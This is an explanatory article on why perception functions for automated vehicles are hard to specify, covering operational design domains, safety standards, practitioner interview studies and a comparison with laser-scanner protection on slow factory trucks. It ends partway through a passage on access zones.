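# Specifying perception functions for automated driving: why it is hard and how the operating domain changes the task

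## Perception functions, specifications and operational design domains

An automated vehicle repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors such as cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) measure the surroundings. The perception function is the software that turns their data into a description of objects, lanes, signals and free space. Planning software uses this description to plan a path, which the steering and brakes follow. The planning software works only from the description, so the vehicle will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

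Engineers who build safety-critical machinery usually begin with a specification, which is a written, checkable statement of what a function must do and under which conditions. For a brake valve, that may be a pressure, a time limit and a temperature range. A perception function is much harder to specify because the statement has to cover whatever may appear on the road and however it may look to a sensor. What may appear depends on where the vehicle drives, so developers restrict an automated vehicle to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, traffic and places in which they designed the system to work. A truck driving slowly around a fenced yard and a taxi in a city centre both need to detect people, but the taxi's specification has to cover far more.

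### From one image to a list of objects

Take a single picture of a suburban street at dusk, from a front camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels. For each pixel the camera records three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so the perception function receives about 6.2 million numbers. An object list made from them might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Object | Distance ahead | Offset from lane centre | Height in image | Confidence |
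|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 40 m | 1 m right | 85 pixels | 0.93 |
| Parked car | 25 m | 3 m right | 120 pixels | 0.99 |
| Stop sign | 60 m | 4 m right | 25 pixels | 0.88 |

Real systems also output the class of every pixel (road, kerb, sky) and the speed of each object, which they estimate by comparing successive images. Developers set a threshold for the confidence value, and the vehicle ignores any entry below it. A low threshold reduces the miss rate, which is the share of real objects that the function fails to report. But it also lets through more false detections, which are reports of an object that is absent or of another kind. A false detection can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

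Even a good list captures only part of the street. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a safety standard for systems that rely on this kind of sensing, describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an incomplete, inaccurate and uncertain projection of the real one.

### Why the function is learned from examples

A rule for recognising pedestrians is hard to write by hand. If it requires an upright shape that is taller than wide and has two legs, it can miss a person whose long coat hides their legs or a person pushing a pram, who may be wider than tall. It can also miss someone stepping out from behind a van, because for a moment only an arm and half a head are visible. The rule describes bodies, but the function receives only numbers, and the numbers for one red jacket change with a passing cloud, a headlamp or a wet lens. The number of different images that the camera above could produce has about 15 million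 digits. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are also too many possible functions mapping images to labelled pixels for anyone to analyse them exhaustively.

So engineers work from examples instead of writing down a rule. People mark the pedestrians, cars and signs in a large collection of images, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its output matches those marks as closely as possible on average. The images and marks serve much of the purpose that a specification would serve in other machinery.

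Two features of this procedure matter for safety. The first is that it averages the error over all examples, so in ordinary training every example counts the same. Safety engineers instead weigh a risk by how often a situation occurs and how bad the outcome would be. Missing a child counts no more in training than missing a litter bin unless developers add weights for severity or put more of the dangerous cases into the data, as Abrecht and colleagues explain.

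The other is that the network can only choose among the classes people gave it. Many detection datasets predate electric scooters, and a function trained on those datasets would generally report a scooter rider as a pedestrian. That is better than not detecting the rider, but a rider may travel at five metres a second and a walker at less than two. Engineers call sensor data out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. The network still returns an answer, but its training gives no assurance that the answer is correct.

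### How far ahead an obstacle must be reported

One requirement on the function follows from school mechanics. Let a vehicle travel at speed v towards something stationary. A delay t passes between the moment the camera takes the image that shows the obstacle and the moment the brakes bite, and in that time the vehicle covers v·t. It then slows at a constant deceleration a and comes to rest after v/a seconds. Since its speed falls evenly from v to zero, its average speed while braking is v/2, and the braking distance is (v/2)·(v/a), or v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

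d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of what car tyres can do on dry asphalt, the formula gives these values:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 24.1 m | 31 m |
| 130 km/h | 18.1 m | 163 m | 181 m |

If the function first detects an obstacle at a distance shorter than d, the vehicle cannot stop in time, however good the planning software is. So d is the minimum distance at which the function must report an obstacle in the vehicle's path. Increasing the speed 13 times increases d about 77 times, because the braking term grows with the square of v.

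Distance also makes the perception task harder. The pedestrian who is 85 pixels tall in the image at 40 m is 19 pixels tall at 181 m. On a flat road, a single camera can estimate the pedestrian's distance from where the feet touch the ground in the image. With the camera 1.4 m above the road, a one-pixel error shifts that estimate by about 0.6 m at 40 m and about 12 m at 181 m.

Engineers often express the same requirement as a time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. The three stopping distances correspond to roughly 0.8, 2.2 and 5.0 seconds. The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary and visible from far enough away. If a child runs out between parked cars 10 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, the child is already within the stopping distance in the first image that shows them, and only a lower speed, not any perception requirement,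 can change that.

### From a safety goal to training data

A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle. Engineers derive the requirements on sensors, software and data from it in a process called the requirements breakdown. Suppose the goal is that the vehicle, at any speed up to 50 km/h, must not hit a pedestrian standing in its lane. The figures in the following breakdown are illustrative, and the process is rarely this straightforward in real projects.

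The required detection range depends first on the stopping distance, which is 31 m at 50 km/h. Stopping 2 m short of the pedestrian raises the range to 33 m. If the estimated distance may be 5 per cent too long, the vehicle may brake late by that much, so the function has to detect the pedestrian at about 35 m. It also has to estimate the pedestrian's lateral position to within perhaps half a metre, because the vehicle need not stop for a pedestrian on the pavement.

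Several components share the half-second of delay. Reading out and processing an image might take 0.1 s, and building up brake pressure 0.2 s. In the remaining 0.2 s, a camera that takes ten images a second can deliver two more, so the vehicle can wait to brake until the pedestrian has appeared in three consecutive images. Each further tenth of a second of delay would require detecting the pedestrian 1.4 m farther away.

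The limit on false detections justifies the wait for three images. Suppose the developers accept one needless emergency stop in 10,000 km. At 50 km/h, this distance takes 200 hours, during which the camera takes 7.2 million images. Hardly any function could process that many images with only one false pedestrian, so requiring three detections in a row makes the target more realistic. The developers must also set a limit on the miss rate, such as at most one pedestrian in a thousand.

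At 35 m, a 1.7 m adult is 97 pixels tall and a 1 m child is 57, so the training data must include many people of about these pixel heights, in varied clothing and postures, some partly hidden. Annotators must mark the position of the feet to within a pixel or two, or the network will learn distance errors from their labels.

The developers then need evidence that the function meets the target. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, the developers need about 3,000 pedestrians in the test data with none missed. To support it separately for each of the eight combinations of day or night, dry or wet weather, and adult or child, they need about 24,000.

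That rule requires independent trials, and 3,000 frames of one man crossing one street count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Abrecht and colleagues consider it very difficult to get even an approximately independent and representative sample of this kind of data, especially for rare events, which can still be too frequent to neglect.

Whether the data should include conditions such as snow, tunnels and horse riders depends on where the vehicle is supposed to drive. The safety goal does not settle which conditions to include.

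### The operational design domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, which sets out the six levels of driving automation. As Abrecht and colleagues cite it, the ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" (or one feature of it) "is specifically designed to function". Its examples include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The April 2021 edition is still current. Of the levels that involve automation, only level 5, full automation, has an unlimited ODD.

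ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, provides a hierarchy of attributes that engineers can use to describe an ODD, in three main groups. Scenery elements stay in place and include zones, junctions, special and temporary structures, and the drivable area with its lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, illumination and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The definition of an ODD in ISO 21448 also includes the vehicle's own speed and the capabilities of its sensors, so a speed limit is part of the domain, just as a road type is.

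*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a very short example of an operational design domain, in which the system may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Shakeri writes these conditions as three statements that a computer could check: road type = motorway, presence of pedestrian = false, and speed < 60 km/h.

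The sentence in words states a legal rule, that pedestrians may not walk on the road, but its formal translation states a physical fact, that no pedestrian is there at that moment. Under the legal reading, a person who walks along the motorway after a breakdown is inside the ODD, and the perception function must report him from at least 43 m away at a vehicle speed of 60 km/h, by the formula above. Under the physical reading, his arrival is an ODD exit, meaning that conditions no longer match the domain. The vehicle can only respond to that exit if something detects him, so this reading doesn't obviously make the function's task easier. A measure that actually keeps people off the road would make it easier.

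Shakeri criticizes the vocabulary. J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and the ISO hierarchy is really a list of attributes of the world, from which each developer selects a domain for one system. Another difficulty is that the sample leaves out many attributes, including rain, darkness, tunnels and roadworks. *OpenODD*, a project by the industry association ASAM to develop a machine-readable ODD language, deals with such gaps through permissive and restrictive definitions, which place every attribute on the underlying list either inside or outside the domain. ASAM concedes that the list itself can never be exhaustive.

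ASAM also gives two examples whose restrictions affect the perception task differently. A low-speed shuttle may have a domain of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system may have a domain of dry, divided four-lane motorway. The shuttle's low speed shortens the distance at which its perception function must detect people, but the function must still detect every kind of person. The motorway system meets fewer kinds of road user but must detect them much farther away.

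Limits on single attributes don't capture how the attributes act together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) observes that experts can often state the range of one parameter easily, but that the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand. The paper instead derives the domain from recorded data, and tries this on synthetic benchmarks and a case from aviation. In driving, stopping distance depends on such a connection. If snow halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², a vehicle at 50 km/h needs 55 m to stop instead of 31 m. An ODD that permits snow and separately permits 50 km/h therefore raises the required detection range by three quarters, in weather that also makes people harder to see.

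Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description in human terms, without pixel-level detail, because the possible combinations of colour, texture and light are practically infinite. In their account, the ODD shapes the training data indirectly. Developers use it to choose which situations to record, and recording on real roads then captures the fine detail that nobody specified. According to ISO 34503, no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence where a vehicle drives, so the ODD boundary has to be objective and the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary.

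### What three safety standards ask of a specification

ISO 26262, the oldest of the three standards, deals with faults. In the concept phase, developers must define the system, analyse its hazards, assess the risks, derive safety goals from that analysis and draw up a functional safety concept. The standard is based on the assumption that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as specified, and it excludes nominal performance. It therefore covers a camera that loses power, but not software that overlooks a pedestrian in images from a working camera. The 2018 edition is still in force but is being revised, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* goes to ballot on 14 October 2026.

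ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when the camera is working, and it treats the specification itself as a possible cause. It defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because it is missing from the specification. Developers must look for such gaps, assess their effects and correct the specification, and they must continue monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale.

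A gap does not always lead to danger. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring vehicles to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the object list is wrong but the vehicle still stops as it should. The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the first full edition, from June 2022. A second edition had reached the working draft stage by July 2026.

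ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, addresses the last part of the breakdown from the vehicle to the trained network and its data. It calls for safety requirements that refine the definition of the inputs the learned component has to handle, restrict its output errors, and set metrics with thresholds. In the pedestrian example, these requirements would be the range of body heights in pixels and the limit of one miss in a thousand. ISO/PAS 8800 also treats the dataset as an engineered product, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It covers machine learning in general but does not cover deep neural networks, which most perception functions use, in detail. The December 2024 edition is the first, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

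## Why engineers say perception requirements cannot be fully written in advance

Safety standards describe the kinds of requirements a perception function needs, but developers have to supply the content. Many developers say they cannot do this completely before they build the function. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who work in or with the Swedish car industry.

### Where the requirements breakdown gets stuck

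*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Seventeen of the 19 talked about breaking down requirements. One participant gave the example of a safety goal that the vehicle should not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours.

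Requirements become difficult to break down at the level of the learned component and its data. One participant could roughly work out how accurate a function must be, but not how precisely annotators must mark the training images, because that depends on how the software uses the marks. The software developers have to translate the accuracy requirement into an annotation requirement themselves, and the participant thought that things easily get lost in that step. Another participant could measure image sharpness objectively, but found that detection doesn't improve in proportion to it. Clients sometimes send an annotation company clear, precise requirements that nobody could meet with the recordings supplied.

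The billion-hour goal also requires an extremely low miss rate and a very large amount of test data. Suppose the vehicle meets a pedestrian in its lane once every ten hours and every miss leads to a collision. It would meet 100 million such pedestrians in a billion hours, and the function could miss only one. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this miss rate would require test data with 300 million such pedestrians and no misses.

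One participant described getting round this by running several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, three detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would together miss one in a billion, and 3,000 test pedestrians could support each detector's figure. But a van can hide a pedestrian from a camera and a lidar at the same time. If all three detectors miss one pedestrian in 100,000 for a shared reason like this, their combined miss rate is already a thousand times too high.

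The participants found it hard to set a target even for a single detector. One asked whether a function that finds every object would be good enough if half of its reports were false. The answer depends on what the vehicle does with a false report, and therefore on speed, traffic and the planning software. Developers can set numerical targets when the task is narrow enough, as in a published specification for emergency braking on an empty country road.

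### Enough children, and who counts as a pedestrian

A participant considering test coverage asked how to tell whether the data contained "enough variety of children" as well as enough children, and whether to divide them by their size in the image or by the conditions around them. If developers chose four heights, five postures, five kinds of clothing, four degrees of occlusion and three levels of light, they would have 1,200 groups. At 3,000 children per group, the test data would need 3.6 million children. A child on a sledge might still fit none of the postures, and nobody knows whether these five attributes are the ones that affect the network.

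Annotators face a related problem, because their instructions have to define what counts as an object of each class. Habibullah and colleagues heard about annotators who had to label whether other vehicles were in the test vehicle's lane. During a lane change the test vehicle is partly in two lanes, and the annotators were unsure which one to use.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines annotation instructions through 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, held between September 2024 and February 2025. One of its examples is uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If annotators disagree, the network learns from contradictory examples. Test results also become hard to interpret, because reporting a construction worker as a pedestrian may count as correct in one image and as a false detection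 in another.

Annotators also interpret some seemingly clear instructions differently, such as "mark only visible parts", according to one interviewee. If a parked car hides the lower 70 cm of a pedestrian 20 m away and an annotator marks only the visible part, the lower edge of the marked area is 70 cm above the road. If that edge is treated as the feet, the distance calculated from a camera 1.4 m above the road will be 40 m, twice the true distance. The developers could add a rule for hidden legs, then one for legs hidden by a semi-transparent fence, and so on, but another interviewee said that guidelines can't be very concise and also cover every detail. One quality expert went further and said that unambiguous annotation requirements are impossible, because images themselves are ambiguous.

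### Whether the operating domain or the use case comes first

The ODD should at least tell developers which conditions the requirements have to cover. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked 13 people how they define an ODD. Seven worked at sensor suppliers (two companies), four at carmakers (three companies), one at a research company and one at the Swedish Transport Administration.

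Two interviewees described opposite procedures. Interviewee F starts with the use case, a short description of what the system should do in a situation, then explores where that situation occurs and derives the ODD from the results. Interviewee K starts with an ODD, selects the use cases that fit it, and widens the ODD as the team learns what the system can do. K's team adjusts the ODD and the use cases "back and forth" until they are consistent.

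The order matters in practice. For a system that drives commuters through traffic jams, engineers who follow F's procedure will find jams in tunnels, at roadworks and in low sun, and may end up with an ODD that their perception function can't handle. Those who follow K's might begin with dry motorways in daylight, which the function can handle, and end up with a system that is rarely available on a winter commute. Heyn and colleagues did hear of overly cautious ODDs, which developers widen in small steps, only after showing that each step is safe. They suspect this happens because the desired behaviour and the conditions depend on each other, so neither can be settled first.

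The interviewees also complained that people leave assumptions undocumented and that nobody knows exactly what "good weather conditions" means. They had no accepted way to argue that an ODD was complete. All 13 wanted more standardisation. ISO 34503 has since provided a common list of attributes, but not a way to argue that an ODD is complete.

Requirements also go out of date during development. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They found that developers retrain networks and replace sensors faster than they update the documents, until the written requirements no longer match what the system does. Tests of the new behaviour fall behind as well. Saeeda and Abraham call this backlog "requirements debt".

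These four studies are not fully independent, because researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg took part in all of them. The researchers also chose interviewees for their expertise, not at random. The studies show that experienced people kept meeting the same difficulties from 2021 to 2025, but they can't show that the task is impossible, since the developers may have lacked time, training or a good method. Ruling that out requires an argument about the task itself.

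### One intersection in words and in pixels

Abrecht and colleagues, who work for the car parts supplier Bosch, argue that perception requirements cannot be fully written in advance. Their example is a single intersection. For planning software, an engineer can describe it by its lanes, lights, signs and road users. Suppose the traffic light has three states, each of the four crossings either has a pedestrian on it or doesn't, and each of the four approaches is empty or has a car, a lorry or a motorcycle at the front. There are then 3 × 2⁴ × 4⁴ = 12,288 combinations, which a computer could check one by one.

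A perception function also needs a description of the light, the weather and the colour and texture of everything in view. With 50 combinations of light and weather, 20 outfits for each pedestrian and ten colours for each vehicle, the count rises to about 27 trillion. All these counts are illustrative. The description still leaves out posture, distance, dirt and reflections. It is also far less detailed than a pixel-level description, and Abrecht and colleagues consider a detailed specification at that level impossible.

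Most of these differences arguably shouldn't matter, and a requirement can cover them without listing each one. "Report a pedestrian in any clothing" covers every outfit, for example. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that specifications are valuable for safety because they can cover a potentially infinite set of cases, which a set of training examples can't. But this requirement doesn't define "pedestrian" in terms of camera data. Engineers can test it on example images, but they can't derive from it what the network will output for other images.

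They also can't list in advance which differences will cause the network to make errors. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. An engineer would be unlikely to list guitars as a relevant condition beforehand. The relevant conditions also depend on the sensors. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, note that metal structures may matter to a vehicle with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant if no sensor responds to it. A complete list of conditions would therefore have to account for a trained network that doesn't exist yet. I find no way around this in the interviews either, since the developers interviewed discover such conditions only after training.

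Recordings from real roads fill in some of this detail, but they sample the ODD unevenly. For example, if one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative test set of 24,000 pedestrians contains about 12 wheelchair users. Even if the function detects all 12, this only shows that its miss rate for wheelchair users is below about a quarter. Developers can record more wheelchair users, but they can't do the same for rare cases they haven't thought of. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that some gap between the data and the ODD will always remain.

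Conditions also change after the recordings are made, as fashions shift, sensors age, and new kinds of vehicle appear, such as electric scooters. Even a specification that was complete at release would later become incomplete.

### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish what people want a system to do, what the specification requires and what the system actually does. They take this model of three circles from Stellet, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*. Suppose that the specification for the intersection requires the vehicle to stop whenever a fixed stop sign is visible ahead. The three behaviours can then come apart as follows:

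| Situation at the intersection | Should the vehicle stop? | Does the specification require it? | Does the vehicle stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road worker holds up a stop sign | Yes | No | No |
| A fixed stop sign ahead applies only to a side road | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patch on the stop sign confuses the network | Yes | Yes | No |

The patch example comes from Abrecht and colleagues, and the other two situations are illustrative. A test against the specification would reveal only the problem with the patch, and only if somebody thought to test a sign with a patch on it. The vehicle passes the test with the side-road sign even though it stops needlessly. The specification has no requirement for the road worker, so there is no test for that situation.

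Poddey and colleagues explain how such differences arise. Developers turn a vague purpose into written requirements, then turn those into a design and software. Every step relies on assumptions, some of which nobody notices. Here, the specification's writers assumed that stop signs stand on posts and apply to whoever can see them. Poddey and colleagues call the resulting difference a deductive gap. Because of this gap, a vehicle can be unsafe even if it fully meets its specification.

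Learned functions add a further difficulty because developers specify their behaviour only indirectly, through the training data, the error measure and the network design. Two networks can score equally well on that measure and still fail on different images. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that tests can't reveal every undesirable property, because they also rely on a limited sample of data.

### Writing requirements after testing

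Many developers would accept most of this but say they don't need complete requirements at the start. One participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues said that "we have to learn through testing". That participant's team starts with rough, obvious requirements and learns on real roads exactly how it wants the vehicle to behave. Another participant's team derives requirements from a database of scenarios, or sequences of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

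In the intersection example, a test driver who sees the vehicle ignore the road worker or stop needlessly for the side-road sign will notice the mistake without consulting the specification. To fix the first mistake, the engineers can add a requirement for hand-held signs, collect images of them, retrain the network and rerun it on all their stored scenarios. Road testing can therefore find errors in the specification itself, which tests against that specification can't do. This answers the complaint that developers can't foresee everything.

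But it only works for situations that occur during the tests. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that the specification doesn't cover, and each occurs once in ten million hours of driving. Together they occur once in 10,000 hours. About 95 of the 1,000 kinds will occur in a million hours of testing. Even if the engineers recognise and permanently fix all of those 95, the other 905 together will still occur once in about 11,000 hours, so the vehicle will encounter an uncovered situation only about 10 per cent less often than before.

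These assumptions are optimistic about testing. Retraining can introduce new errors, so earlier results may not apply to the new network, and Saeeda and Abraham found that retesting often lags behind. Developers would like to do much of this work in simulation, where it is cheaper and nobody gets hurt. But a simulation can vary only the conditions built into it, and Habibullah and colleagues heard that it is hard to collect enough real data on rare, dangerous cases to simulate them realistically.

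Testing specialists outside the Swedish studies reported similar limits. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (2022), Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 German-speaking experts from industry and research. Several said that simulation could not yet replace road tests, and one saw a need for a formal criterion for when a team has tested enough. The experts also expected to discover some relevant scenarios only after release.

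Developers can still use testing to estimate how incomplete their requirements are. In the example, about 90 of the kinds of situation will have occurred exactly once during the million hours. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides this number by the hours driven. By this estimate, a situation that the requirements do not cover will occur about once every 11,000 hours, which matches the true rate for the kinds that never occurred in testing. The estimate assumes that later driving resembles the test driving, and it does not identify the missing situations.

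For a safety case, such an estimate may be more useful than a claim of completeness. ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, not that none exist. Poddey and colleagues likewise aim for a system without unreasonable risk, and hold that a perfectly valid one cannot be achieved in an open environment. Whether one uncovered situation in 11,000 hours is acceptable depends on how many of these situations lead to harm and how severe that harm is.

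Developers can also reduce the number of situations the vehicle may meet. In 2022, Heyn and colleagues described this as a current answer to the safety problem and gave factory sites, harbours and mines as examples. If a restricted site excludes 990 of the 1,000 uncovered kinds, the vehicle will meet any of the remaining ten only once in a million hours. Reaching that rate by testing alone would take about 46 million hours.

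## Slow vehicles on private ground: factory trucks and automated parking

Driverless trucks carry pallets around factories and warehouses at a few kilometres an hour, in aisles where people also work. They can avoid hitting anyone without a neural network. A laser scanner near the floor measures distances, and the truck stops if anything ahead is too close. Engineers can specify this task almost completely because the truck is slow and the site has access control, which limits which people and vehicles may enter. A driverless car in a public parking garage can be just as slow, but anyone may walk in front of it, including a small child. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of low speed from that of access control.

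The safety standard for factory trucks is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). It covers automated guided vehicles and mobile robots that carry loads, but not driving on public roads or the additional hazards of trucks intended for areas open to the public. The published edition dates from June 2023, and the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a draft revision.

### How a laser scanner checks a protective field

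SICK's *outdoorScan3* (2023) is the operating manual for a safety laser scanner that works indoors and outdoors. The scanner sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 20 nanoseconds has travelled about 6 m, to an object 3 m away and back. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses across a horizontal fan of up to 275 degrees, and each rotation produces a list of distances, one per direction. With a measurement every half degree, the list has about 550 entries, compared with 6.2 million numbers in the camera image described earlier.

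Engineers then draw an area in front of the truck, called the protective field, and store the distance to its edge for every direction. If a measured distance is shorter than the stored one, something is inside the field. A raindrop could cause a single short measurement, so the scanner waits until the object has appeared in several rotations (two by default). It then switches off its safety output and the truck brakes. If r(θ) is the measured distance in direction θ and R(θ) is the distance to the edge of the field, the core of the rule is:

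stop if r(θ) < R(θ) in n consecutive rotations

This rule does not refer to pedestrians, clothing or light levels. An engineer can work out its result for any list of distances, including those no scanner has recorded, which nobody can do for a neural network given a new image.

The protective field of this scanner reaches at most 4 m. A separate warning field reaches up to 40 m and can trigger a horn, for example, but SICK forbids using it as a safety function. One reason for the difference is that the beams are half a degree apart, which puts them 3.5 cm apart at 4 m but 35 cm apart at 40 m, wide enough for a leg to fit between them.

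A truck usually needs more than one field, because a short one is enough for approaching a loading station slowly but not for driving down an aisle. The truck's controller selects the scanner's field. If the truck speeds up before the longer field is active, a person may already be standing inside that field, too close for the truck to stop in time. SICK therefore tells engineers to calculate how early to start the switch, and lists 28 milliseconds as the time for processing a signal that arrives over the network.

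### How speed determines the length of the field

The field must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, which follows from the formula given earlier. SICK adds several supplements:

- The scanner's own measurement tolerance.
- 350 mm if there is a retroreflector, such as reflective tape, within 6 m of the field.
- Up to 150 mm because the beam hits the leg above the foot, and a truck with little ground clearance could run over the toes.
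- An allowance for brakes that weaken with age.

The following figures are for an illustrative truck with a total delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², which is gentle enough to keep a load in place. The measurement tolerance is 0.1 m, and the allowance for ageing brakes is 10 per cent of the braking distance. There is a reflector nearby.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Supplements | Length of protective field |
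|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 km/h | 0.8 m | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| 7.2 km/h | 2.6 m | 0.8 m | 3.4 m |
| 9 km/h | 3.9 m | 0.9 m | 4.8 m |

The last field is longer than the scanner's 4 m range. In that case, SICK instructs users to reduce the speed and calculate again, which gives this truck a maximum of about 8 km/h. The scanner's range therefore limits the truck's speed, whereas in the earlier example of a car and a pedestrian, the speed was given and the engineers had to find a perception function with enough range.

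The calculation also assumes that a person in the vehicle's way recognises the danger and stands still, so SICK counts only the vehicle's speed. In the same manual, the calculation for a fixed machine allows for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. The illustrative truck needs 2.3 s to stop from 7.2 km/h, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.7 m. To allow for this, the field would have to be 7.1 m long instead of 3.4 m. With a range of 4 m, the truck's maximum speed would fall from about 8 to about 4 km/h.

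So the assumption roughly doubles the permitted speed. It is reasonable only because SICK intends the scanner for industrial areas that are closed to the public and "can only be entered by briefed adult personnel".

People can still get the dimensions of the field wrong. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied laser scanners on mobile machinery because this had happened in practice. It stresses that the measured distances contain errors and that installers must add the supplement given in the manufacturer's instructions. But such mistakes are easy to find, because an inspector can put an object at the edge of the field and check whether the truck stops in time.

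### Test bodies in place of people

ISO 3691-4 requires trucks to detect persons in their path and has a separate clause on how to test this. The usual test bodies are two cylinders that go back to EN 1525, the older European standard for driverless trucks. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path, roughly like the trunk of a person on the floor. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high and stands upright like a leg.

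SICK's instructions for vehicles match these shapes. They give 70 mm as a sufficient resolution for detecting a leg, and they limit the height of the scan plane to 200 mm so that the scanner also detects people lying down. They define the protective field as the area in which the scanner detects a test object specified by the manufacturer.

Cylinders can stand in for people when testing the scanner because it responds only to distance. Engineers know that an object must cross the scan plane, be wide enough and reflect enough light to be detected. A test with a dark cylinder therefore also covers a trouser leg, a crate or a dropped fire extinguisher that meets the same three conditions. Cylinders would not be an adequate substitute when testing a neural network, which may find every cylinder and still overlook a person in a raincoat. The developers interviewed in Sweden had no comparable list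 of the properties that matter for their networks.

It also makes the test much smaller. The earlier figure of 3,000 test pedestrians per condition came from treating each pedestrian as a random sample from a population whose variety nobody can describe. With the scanner, a test engineer can put the cylinders at the corners and edges of the field, where detection is hardest, and repeat this for each speed and direction of travel.

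SICK also states that the protective field meets performance level d under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which means that dangerous faults occur on average less than once in a million hours. This rate covers equipment faults, but not cases where a working scanner cannot detect a person because no part of them crosses the scan plane.

### Why the truck need not know what is in front of it

The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both. For a car on a public road, the illustrative limit on needless emergency stops was one in 10,000 km. A truck that averages 5.4 km/h covers 43 km in an eight-hour shift. If it stops needlessly ten times in that shift, its rate per kilometre is about 2,300 times the car's limit, but each stop may delay it by only a few seconds. The truck brakes gently and has no fast traffic behind it. ISO 3691-4 also provides for the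 truck to restart automatically once the cause of the stop has gone.

Engineers can therefore accept many false detections on a factory truck to avoid misses, because a false detection delays the truck but rarely endangers anyone. However, a truck that stops every few metres is useless, and its operators will want to shorten the field or switch the scanner off. SICK mentions a manual bypass, but only where rules permit it and a suitably trained person is watching the vehicle.

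### What the test bodies leave out

The cylinders stand or lie on the floor, but some obstacles are above it. For example, a forklift might stand in the aisle with its forks raised to chest height and pointing at the truck. The scan plane passes under the forks, so the scanner first detects the forklift's body, 3.4 m away. The truck needs 2.6 m to stop from 7.2 km/h, so it would stop 0.8 m from the body. But the fork tips are 1.2 m in front of the body, so the truck hits them at about 3 km/h.

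A ladder poses a similar problem. Its rails may be narrower than 70 mm, and the person on it has both feet above the scan plane. SICK also warns that the scanner doesn't detect transparent objects, such as glass doors.

If the load is wider than the truck, the field has to be as wide as the load, plus the supplements on both sides. Engineers can calculate this width only if they know the widest load in advance, and someone at the site then has to keep wider loads off the truck. The standard has no safety requirements for towed trailers, although it counts the area a trailer sweeps as part of the truck's path.

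Extra sensors higher up on the truck could detect some of these things. The site operator can also prevent the situation, for example by requiring drivers to lower their forks when they park.

### What the site operator supplies

ISO 3691-4 treats the ground the truck drives on as part of the safety measures, and an annex sets out how to prepare it. The standard classifies areas by who may enter. A confined zone is enclosed and intended to keep everyone out. A restricted zone is also enclosed, but authorised persons may enter, whom the operating company has designated and trained on the specific hazards. A public zone is open to everyone, including people with no training or instruction.

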